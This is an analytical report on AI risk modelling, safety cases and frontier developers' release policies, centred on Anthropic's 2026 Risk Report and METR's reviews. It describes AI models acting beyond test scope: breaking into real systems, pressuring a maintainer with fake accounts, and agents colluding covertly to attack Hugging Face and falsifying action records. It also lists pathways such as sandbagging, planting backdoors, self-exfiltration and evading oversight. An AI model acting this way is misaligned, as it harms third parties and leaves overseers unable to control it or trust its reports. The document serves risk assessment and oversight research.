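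Testing alone can't, in practice, show that a system's failure rate is extremely low. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a billion, they would need about three billion trials without a failure. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this problem by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If three independent parts each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A trained model can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and three copies of it would tend to make the same mistakes. Attackers also search for inputs that make it fail, so a random sample of trials would understate the danger.

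Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe, and into methods for understanding how current ones work. That research is worth funding, but a developer deciding on a release now can't count on it. Even a successful proof would cover only properties that someone had stated precisely. "This program never writes to that disk" is precise enough to prove, but "this model never helps anyone make a weapon" is harder to define, because whether an answer helps depends on who is asking and what else they know.

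Fixed requirements are more practical for the equipment and procedures around a model than for the model itself. Microsoft proposes that every AI agent have only the permissions its task needs, that controls outside the model enforce those limits, and that an external brake be able to pause, isolate or shut down high-consequence systems. An inspector can check whether an agent has access to a network, or whether the brake stops it within a stated time, without understanding how the model reasons. SUBSAFE's approach to evidence would suit these checks well.

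These requirements would still leave some routes to harm open. A brake doesn't help if the operators fail to notice the problem, or if someone has stolen a copy of the model. It also does little against misuse, because the model may finish giving a dangerous answer before anyone reacts. If a harm is grave enough to need a guarantee and no control can provide one, the remaining fixed requirement is a ban on building or releasing systems that could cause it. A regulator can impose such a ban without estimating the probability of disaster, but it needs a reliable test of whether a system has the forbidden ability, even when the system tries to hide it.

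## From risk model to release decision

After a developer compares its risk estimate with a limit, it still has to decide what to do with the AI model. It has options besides releasing or withholding the model, and each option depends on a different part of the risk model.

| Decision | What the developer needs from the risk model |
|---|---|
| Release without special safeguards | The risk from everyone who might use the model, including people who modify it if the weights are public |
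| Release with safeguards | How much harm the safeguards prevent, and what refused users do next |
| Restricted release | Who could misuse or leak access, how much defenders gain from it, and how soon rival models will catch up |
| Internal use only | Harm that can start inside the company, such as theft of the model, sabotaged research or a faster route to a more dangerous successor |
| Delay | What will have changed by the end, such as repaired software flaws or better safeguards |
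| Stop training | Harm that could happen before training ends, and the abilities that more training would probably add |

The options also differ in how easily the developer can reverse them. Suppose that, in the invented hospital example, the developer releases the model with a filter and expects $24.4 million of extra damage a year, but the true figure is $60 million. If the developer hosts the model and takes three months to notice and add stronger safeguards, the extra damage over those months is $15 million. If it has published the weights, the damage continues at $60 million a year. A developer can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about a release that it can reverse.

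The value of a delay depends mostly on what other people do in the meantime. Without safeguards, the hospital model adds $45.1 million of damage a year, so holding it back for three months avoids about $11.3 million. If a rival offers an equally helpful model after one month, the delay avoids only about $3.8 million. But if the hospitals use the three months to halve the failure rate of their backups, they also halve the damage in every year after the release.

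### Harm before public release

A decision made just before public release comes too late to prevent some harms, because a model can cause damage during testing. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted.

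AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. Telling it this did not lower the rate of attacks, so such a warning shouldn't count as a barrier in a risk model.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%. We can infer little from that figure about ordinary customers, who get a model with safeguards, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to run a similar test again. A review before public release would never consider that question, because the company doesn't offer the public a version without safeguards.

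Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude broke into real third-party systems. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic identified it only in August, after its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A risk model for testing therefore needs a scenario in which the isolation fails and nobody notices for months.

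Internal use exposes a company to such risks for longer. A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, or customers may never use it at all, and staff often give the model access to code, computing power and research. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) focuses on "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control.

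In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains why misaligned models (those with aims or tendencies that people would object to) are most likely to cause harm inside AI companies. A model that helps build its successor could influence how the company trains it and tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge safety. This damage may happen before anyone considers releasing the successor.

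Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic makes this determination itself, and may do so well after staff start using the model. Outsiders therefore learn about the decision to use the model after it has been made, although Anthropic also describes a private review before internal deployment.

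One such model already in use is "Model 2", which Anthropic intends to keep for internal use, as Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Keeping it internal prevents misuse by customers but does not change the risks from internal use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now thinks rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research.

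### What a safety case adds

A risk model gives the decision-maker scenarios and estimates. Many developers turn these into a reason for acting by writing a safety case. They start from a conclusion, split it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each one.

For the hospital model, the conclusion might be that releasing the AI model with the filter and the bans adds less than $30 million of damage a year. That would depend on at least three claims: the scenarios cover the important routes to harm, the filter works on 80% of attempts, and the bans prevent 80% of the additional attempts. The risk model supplies the scenarios and the estimate of $7.2 million, and shows which figures matter most. The formula takes the filter's 80% as an input, so the safety case has to include an argument that a particular red-team test justifies it. Even a sound argument about the filter would not support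 the conclusion if the scenarios left out an important route, such as gangs getting in through a supplier.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case about scheming depends on a risk model in the same way. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. The researchers used five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. This conclusion follows only if every serious route to such harm requires those abilities. The argument no longer holds if a model passes the tests or fails them on purpose.

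Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has a more general objection to safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence in favour and explain away the rest. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include a search for counter-evidence. In the version by the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors must record and address "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. Critics can also attack specific steps in a written argument.

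Risk modellers can show this bias too, by leaving out an awkward scenario or choosing a favourable baseline. The defenders' reply is convincing when the person looking for defeaters gains nothing from a release and can change the conclusion. Otherwise, listing defeaters may have no effect on the result.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines a risk model with something close to a safety case. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July. It assesses the risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from automated research, and from chemical and biological weapons, which it divides into novel and non-novel.

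The misalignment part is the most formal. Its threat model concerns an AI model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to manipulate or tamper with them, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

| Target | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort across much of it; undermining particular projects |
| Later AI models | Hiding backdoors in code for them to use; poisoning their training data |
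| The company's control | Copying itself out and operating independently; running unnoticed inside the company |
| Other institutions | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

The total risk is then a sum:

total = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that somebody engineered

For the first term, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that it already knows about from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow circumstances that tests may miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

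risk = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic fills in these factors with words, supported by numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before mitigation | Would the company prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
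| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate claim | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Three claims are not in the table. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight without detection. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so the risk through other pathways is low. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

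Mowshowitz accepts the formulas but points out that they are true by definition, since any risk is either known or unknown. The difficulty lies in finding values for the factors. The structure is still useful because a critic can say exactly which value seems too low.

It also reveals how much depends on Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. In the hospital's fault tree, one administrator's password defeated two defences at once, and Claim 1 plays a similar part here. Suppose, with invented figures, that two later claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong if Claim 1 holds and a 60% chance if it doesn't, and that Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each later claim is then wrong 15% of the time. Multiplying 15% by 15% suggests that both are wrong 2.25% of the time, but the correct figure is 4.5%:

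0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.045

The same caution applies within Claim 3. Anthropic supports its judgement that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. It describes two of these as making pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support the stronger conclusion if they were independent, but they are only partly independent, because a model that could hide its behaviour would weaken several of them at once.

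Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to try many times to cause catastrophic harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Further attempts would add much less if the model acted only where it expected nobody to look. Mowshowitz also worries that dangerous behaviour might resemble the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

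### Is the threat modelling sufficient?

Claim 7 addresses the coverage problem that every set of scenarios has. Anthropic argues, roughly, that it searched carefully for pathways, found these eight, and has good reasons to think each one unlikely or containable. Mowshowitz disputes that ruling out the eight rules out the rest. The company designed its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, so success against them is little evidence that the safeguards would work against a pathway it never considered. He compares this to testing a model on examples it has already seen.

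He also thinks the threat model is too narrow because it covers intentional harm but excludes honest mistakes and harm that an AI system causes incidentally while pursuing something else. His counterexample is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He describes most of the harm as incidental, including the corruption of part of OpenAI's own training process. An analyst who asked only whether the agents meant to sabotage research could easily have missed that harm.

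His objections seem right, since there is no accepted test for whether a set of pathways is complete. Claim 7 would be easier to defend if it were weakened to the claim that nobody at the company or among its reviewers has yet described a further pathway that is plausible and likely to end in catastrophe.

Anthropic does record several defeaters. It lists four ways in which its conclusion might be wrong:

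- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Anthropic also publishes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may find errors, but Claude is hardly independent in a dispute about whether Claude models hide things. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. This is a little harsh about the overall rating, since by his own account the claims alone implied a "very low" risk through the eight pathways, and Anthropic raised this to "low" to allow for uncertainty. He adds that the overall rating had to be at least "low" anyway, because Claim 8 gives one part of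 the total risk that rating.

Other ratings have also changed since February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". Automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the company's best task-based tests had become saturated. The rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons also worsened after Anthropic discovered that its filters had not covered the contractors' chats. The February rating had assumed a barrier was fully in place when it was partly missing. More careful modelling of the pathways would not have corrected this, because the error was a factual assumption about the company's own systems.

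### From a rating to a decision

The Responsible Scaling Policy connects these ratings only loosely to decisions. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months rather than one for each release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model only if that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed.

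For each threat model, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after mitigation. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts write the first draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

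The approval rule changes if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger other developers would create anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve. This is a sensible precaution because, in a competitive market, a company can use that argument to excuse almost any release.

Anthropic sets no rating or number above which it must stop. When its rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low", the policy required no response. Readers of the Risk Report can check whether the evidence supports "low", but they can't tell from the policy whether "moderate" would have stopped a release. Two executives decide by weighing risks against benefits, and the policy doesn't define a common unit for measuring both.

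Earlier versions were stricter. Until February 2026, the company promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the change weakens the link between a risk model and a decision, because a finding of high risk no longer leads automatically to a halt.

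The policy still promises a delay in two situations. Both require that the company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
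- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

Both conditions concern what other companies are doing, which a model of Anthropic's own risks can't show. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. It explains each change, and some vagueness is hard to avoid with new risks. But a threshold doesn't bind a company that can change it after seeing its test results. Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model may be about to trigger it, even if the rule now looks badly designed.

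### METR's reviews

METR reviewed two parts of the August Risk Report, with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) cover the misalignment part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the methodology. Reviewers with this access can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they can't check that evidence against its records.

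METR had much more access for its work on automated research. Under the policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI.
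- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine, so a year at the doubled rate would multiply them by 81.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

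METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold serves as an early warning, which should come before the risk is high. METR had also reviewed the February assessment in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

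On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

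The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Only the private wording conveyed this uncertainty. The sensible response is to act as if the threshold might have been crossed, since preparing late is much worse than preparing early.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and if the evidence would help competitors, publishing it could increase the risk. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement of evidence outsiders can't see. METR also lacked unrestricted access to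 Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers progress the company observes or expects. The filing therefore doesn't show that the August wording was false, although it came only three months later.

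The practical effect is less clear. The policy requires a full external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. But the policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, while Anthropic's statement is based on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic should say which of its current models, if any, it now considers highly capable.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

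The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also start from capability thresholds, but they connect those thresholds to decisions more directly than Anthropic's policy does.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated research; misalignment |
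| After a model crosses a threshold | Planned mitigations, and an analysis in a Risk Report | Sufficient safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at the "Critical" level | A safety case before public release |
| Internal use | Private review, with published analysis later for the riskiest models | Safeguards during development at the "Critical" level | A safety case for large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities |
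| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company's governance bodies |

OpenAI comes closest to defining the harm it wants to prevent. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Like California's SB 53, however, OpenAI's framework gives no probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable, so "sufficient" safeguards could mean very different levels of protection.

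The companies also set different thresholds for automated research. One way to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress. The same acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's top level, so a statement that a developer has or hasn't crossed its threshold is hard to interpret without the definition.

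OpenAI, like Anthropic, takes competitors into account. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind's rule is the clearest about internal use, because it requires the argument before a large-scale internal deployment. None of the three companies sets a limit on expected harm, so even a very good estimate of that harm would only inform the decision.

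### Explaining actual decisions

Two releases in 2026 show how much of a release decision readers can reconstruct from the published risk modelling. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards.

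Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Yet the company's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the August Risk Report doesn't treat them as a main threat model either, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which Anthropic dated 7 April, concerns the danger that Mythos Preview might be misaligned. Its threat model and pathways can help explain why the company considered the model safe enough for its partners to use, but not why everyone else had to wait. Under OpenAI's framework, which has a cyber threshold, the same ability would very likely have required safeguards.

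The decision may well have been right. A full explanation would have compared the damage attackers could do with open access, the flaws defenders could fix first, and the time before a rival model caught up. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the advantage lies mainly in exploitation, much of the benefit of early access comes from fixing flaws that defenders already know about. The value of a restricted release then depends heavily on how fast organisations install fixes.

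The biology safeguards are the easiest part of Fable 5's release to explain. The company's policy sets a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make catastrophic weapons. For such models, the company promises filters, access controls for trusted users and continued attempts to break the safeguards. The near-total block on biology questions at launch follows from that threat model.

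The evidence on automated research was weaker. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, the version for selected users, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and published the results on 9 June, the day of the launch. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the results, which fitted the existing trend, and on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. The inference was reasonable, but an argument from a trend fails if a model's abilities jump ahead of that trend.

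*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

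Such a pause limits what customers can do with new models, but doesn't by itself limit internal use, where much of the danger from misalignment lies according to the company's own threat model. The company also needs a way to decide when to resume. It could use a risk model for this by naming the scenarios that worry it most, the safeguards that would bring their risk within a stated limit, and the test results that would show those safeguards working.

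## Checking, reviewing and updating the risk model

Forecasters normally measure their accuracy by comparing their predictions with what happened. Nobody can do this for forecasts of the catastrophes in AI risk models, because those catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show that an untested risk model is valid, and that the events that would test it are the ones it is supposed to help prevent.

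Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about which of two risk models is right when both give it a low probability. Suppose one model puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by only (0.999 / 0.99)¹⁰, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about 330 such years to favour it by 20 to 1, and AI systems and their users would have changed many times by then.

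### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented hospital example, the release with the 80% filter adds $24.4 million of damage a year, against a limit of $30 million. Here is what happens when the analyst changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Extra damage a year | Where the release fails |
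|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group, with AI | 25 to 35 | $16.3 million to $32.4 million | Above 33.5 |
| Share of attempts the filter works on | 90% to 50% | $21.8 million to $32.2 million | Below 58% |
| Damage per success | $150,000 to $250,000 | $18.3 million to $30.5 million | Above $246,000 |
| Attempts that get a password, with AI | 35% to 45% | $22.7 million to $26.1 million | Nowhere in this range |

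More research on passwords wouldn't change this decision, but a better count of attempts might. Changing inputs one at a time can also miss problems that appear only when several change together. The release passes if each group makes 32 attempts, if the filter works on only 70% of attempts, or if each success costs $220,000. If all three are true at once, the extra damage is $33.4 million and the release fails. Sensitivity analysis can't reveal a missing scenario, because the model has no input for it.

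Analysts can also check whether the ranking of causes stays the same when they use different experts' answers. In the hospital example, the rise in attempts per group accounts for 38% of the uplift, more than any other cause. If another expert thought that AI raises attempts by only 10% but makes the password step 60% more likely to succeed, the share for attempts would fall to 10% and the share for passwords would rise to about half. The developer would then have more reason to restrict help with phishing than to work on bans. A stable ranking shows that the advice doesn't depend on one person's opinion, although the experts may all share a mistake.

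A trial can test a risk model's estimate for a single step. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial's result with the estimate before adding the new data to the model, since a model will fit data that analysts have already used to adjust it. The laboratory trial of 153 novices shows why this is worthwhile. The trial's planners had expected a success rate without AI that was almost three times too high, and a risk model that used that rate would have had the same error at that step. Even a perfect set of such trials would not test the estimated number of attempts or any dependence between the steps.

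Backtesting compares a risk model's output with past harms, so it works best for harms that are common and fairly small. An analyst could use data up to 2024 to forecast ransomware losses in 20 industries for 2025, with a 90% range for each. About 18 of the actual losses should fall inside their ranges. If only 11 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the same analyst's ranges for rarer harms probably are too. The ranges have to allow for year-to-year variation, unlike SaferAI's published ranges for average damage.

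Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues warned that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. A poor match between a risk model's predictions and the records may therefore be due to errors in the records. A good match is limited evidence that the model is right about catastrophes, because a model could correctly predict thousands of $200,000 losses and still be badly wrong about a single $10 billion loss, which might come about in a completely different way.

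### Several risk models instead of one

Since no single check is enough, the workshop's 22 experts were moving towards the view that the field needs several risk models with different structures. One reason is that a risk model designed to show whether a limit has been crossed may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best. Another is that comparing risk models reveals which conclusions depend on a questionable assumption.

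For the hospital example, an analyst might build three. The first is the original formula. In the second, hospitals respond to the attacks by improving their detection software. In the third, the profits attract 200 criminal groups instead of 120. This table gives the annual damage with AI, in millions of dollars:

| Risk model | No measure | 80% filter | Bans that stop 80% of additional attempts | Backups that fail half as often |
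|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 69.1 | 48.4 | 44.5 | 34.6 |
| Hospitals respond | 48.4 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 24.2 |
| More groups join | 115.2 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 |

The totals without any measure differ by a factor of more than two, but the filter ranks last in every row. A decision-maker can rely on that ranking more than on any of the totals. The choice between bans and backups depends on how many new groups appear, which should be investigated next. A simple average of the three totals, $77.6 million, would hide this.

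Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with a better record, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Jackson and colleagues suggest it for AI too, but there is no record of predicted catastrophes from which to calculate the weights. It seems better to show all the results and explain why they differ. Agreement between risk models is weaker evidence when they share experts or scenarios. For example, all three hospital models leave out gangs that get in through a supplier.

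### Ranking safeguards and certifying safety

A risk model can be accurate enough to rank safeguards but far too inaccurate to certify that a release is safe. Suppose each successful attack on a hospital costs $2 million instead of $200,000. Every figure in the table would rise tenfold. The measures would keep the same order, but the extra damage with the filter would rise from $24.4 million to $244 million, far above the limit.

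An error that affects every option equally cancels out when an analyst compares safeguards, but it remains in the estimate of total risk. To certify safety, the analyst therefore needs that total to be accurate, along with good coverage of the scenarios and a defensible upper estimate. A lower or central estimate is often enough for choosing between safeguards.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which concluded that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The same evidence might have been adequate for deciding what to test next. Analysts should state which decision a risk model is meant to inform, so that nobody later uses a model built to rank risks as proof of safety.

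### A register of assumptions

A risk model contains dozens of assumptions, and many will go out of date. If 20 assumptions each have an independent 95% chance of still being true after a year, the chance that all 20 will be is 36%. The workshop participants therefore wanted a system that records each assumption with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it.

This invented entry is one that a developer might have written in June 2026:

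| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | AI agents in a test cannot contact one another or outside systems |
| Where the risk model uses it | The chance that a test harms outsiders; the treatment of each run as independent |
| Evidence | A review of the test set-up; no known escapes |
| Confidence | 95% for the next six months |
| What would overturn it | Contact between two runs, unexplained outside traffic, or a complaint from another organisation |
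| Who checks, and how | The security team, after every large test, using records that the agents can't change |
| What happens if it fails | Pause similar tests; recalculate both estimates |

The July attack on Hugging Face would have invalidated this entry within weeks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The developer would then have to replace the assumption with a probability of escape and add safeguards that still work after an agent escapes.

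The most useful field is probably the one for what would overturn the assumption, because staff then know what to watch for. Without it, they may see an odd connection between two runs and treat it as a technical fault. The field for who checks the assumption also matters, because customer logs, threat reports and incident databases are useful only if somebody has access to them and the authority to act.

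The reliability of tests should have its own entry. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A risk model that takes test scores as inputs could become less accurate even if nobody changes it.

### When to update

The workshop didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but participants generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates, with fixed dates playing a smaller part. Reasonable triggers include:

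- A developer releases a significantly more capable AI model, or starts using one internally.
- Somebody documents a new kind of attack.
- A test gives a result outside the range the analysts expected.
- New information overturns an assumption in the register.
- A near miss shows that a barrier failed, even though little harm followed.

METR (2026) treated two of its own security incidents as near misses. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up credits. In a later one, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security.

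Reviewing the risk model only on fixed dates works badly when things change quickly. If reviews happen every six months, an assumption that fails at a random moment stays in use for three months on average. When little has changed, a review may be wasted effort.

A review triggered by an event happens only if somebody notices the event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic took about seven months to identify its January test incident. Reviews on a fixed schedule give staff a reason to look for problems that nobody has reported, so it makes sense to have both kinds of review.

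The EU Code requires an update when an earlier justification no longer holds. It also generally requires one at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market.

Triggers can also come too often for a team to rebuild its whole risk model each time. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, counts a new case of agents exceeding their instructions every week or two since late August. At that rate, a team can correct the affected entry in the register straight away, recalculate the estimates that depend on it, and leave the rest until the next full review.

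### The 2026 incidents as a test of threat models

The Hugging Face attack gave researchers a rare chance to compare published threat models with a serious event. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out how to communicate during an evaluation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

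Some threat models had covered part of this. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an earlier essay on LessWrong, identified rogue use inside AI companies as a risk and called for better monitoring. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published before the attack, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). The July agents only partly fit that description because they were taking part in an authorised test, but the warning was broadly right.

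A correct warning about the type of event still left experts with a poor idea of how it would unfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the investigators. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she began, although she already knew that an attack had taken place. She had imagined a few separate escapes by agents that wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Each of the investigators' findings undermines an assumption that a risk model might contain:

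| What the investigators found | Assumption it undermines |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of separate agents worked together | Each run is independent |
| Agents built lasting channels for messages | Isolated agents can't share what they learn |
| Most attackers wanted to find out how the test was scored | The assigned task shows what agents will target |
| Some agents risked failing their own task to help others | Each agent pursues only its own score |
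| About 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified actions | Records show what the agents did |

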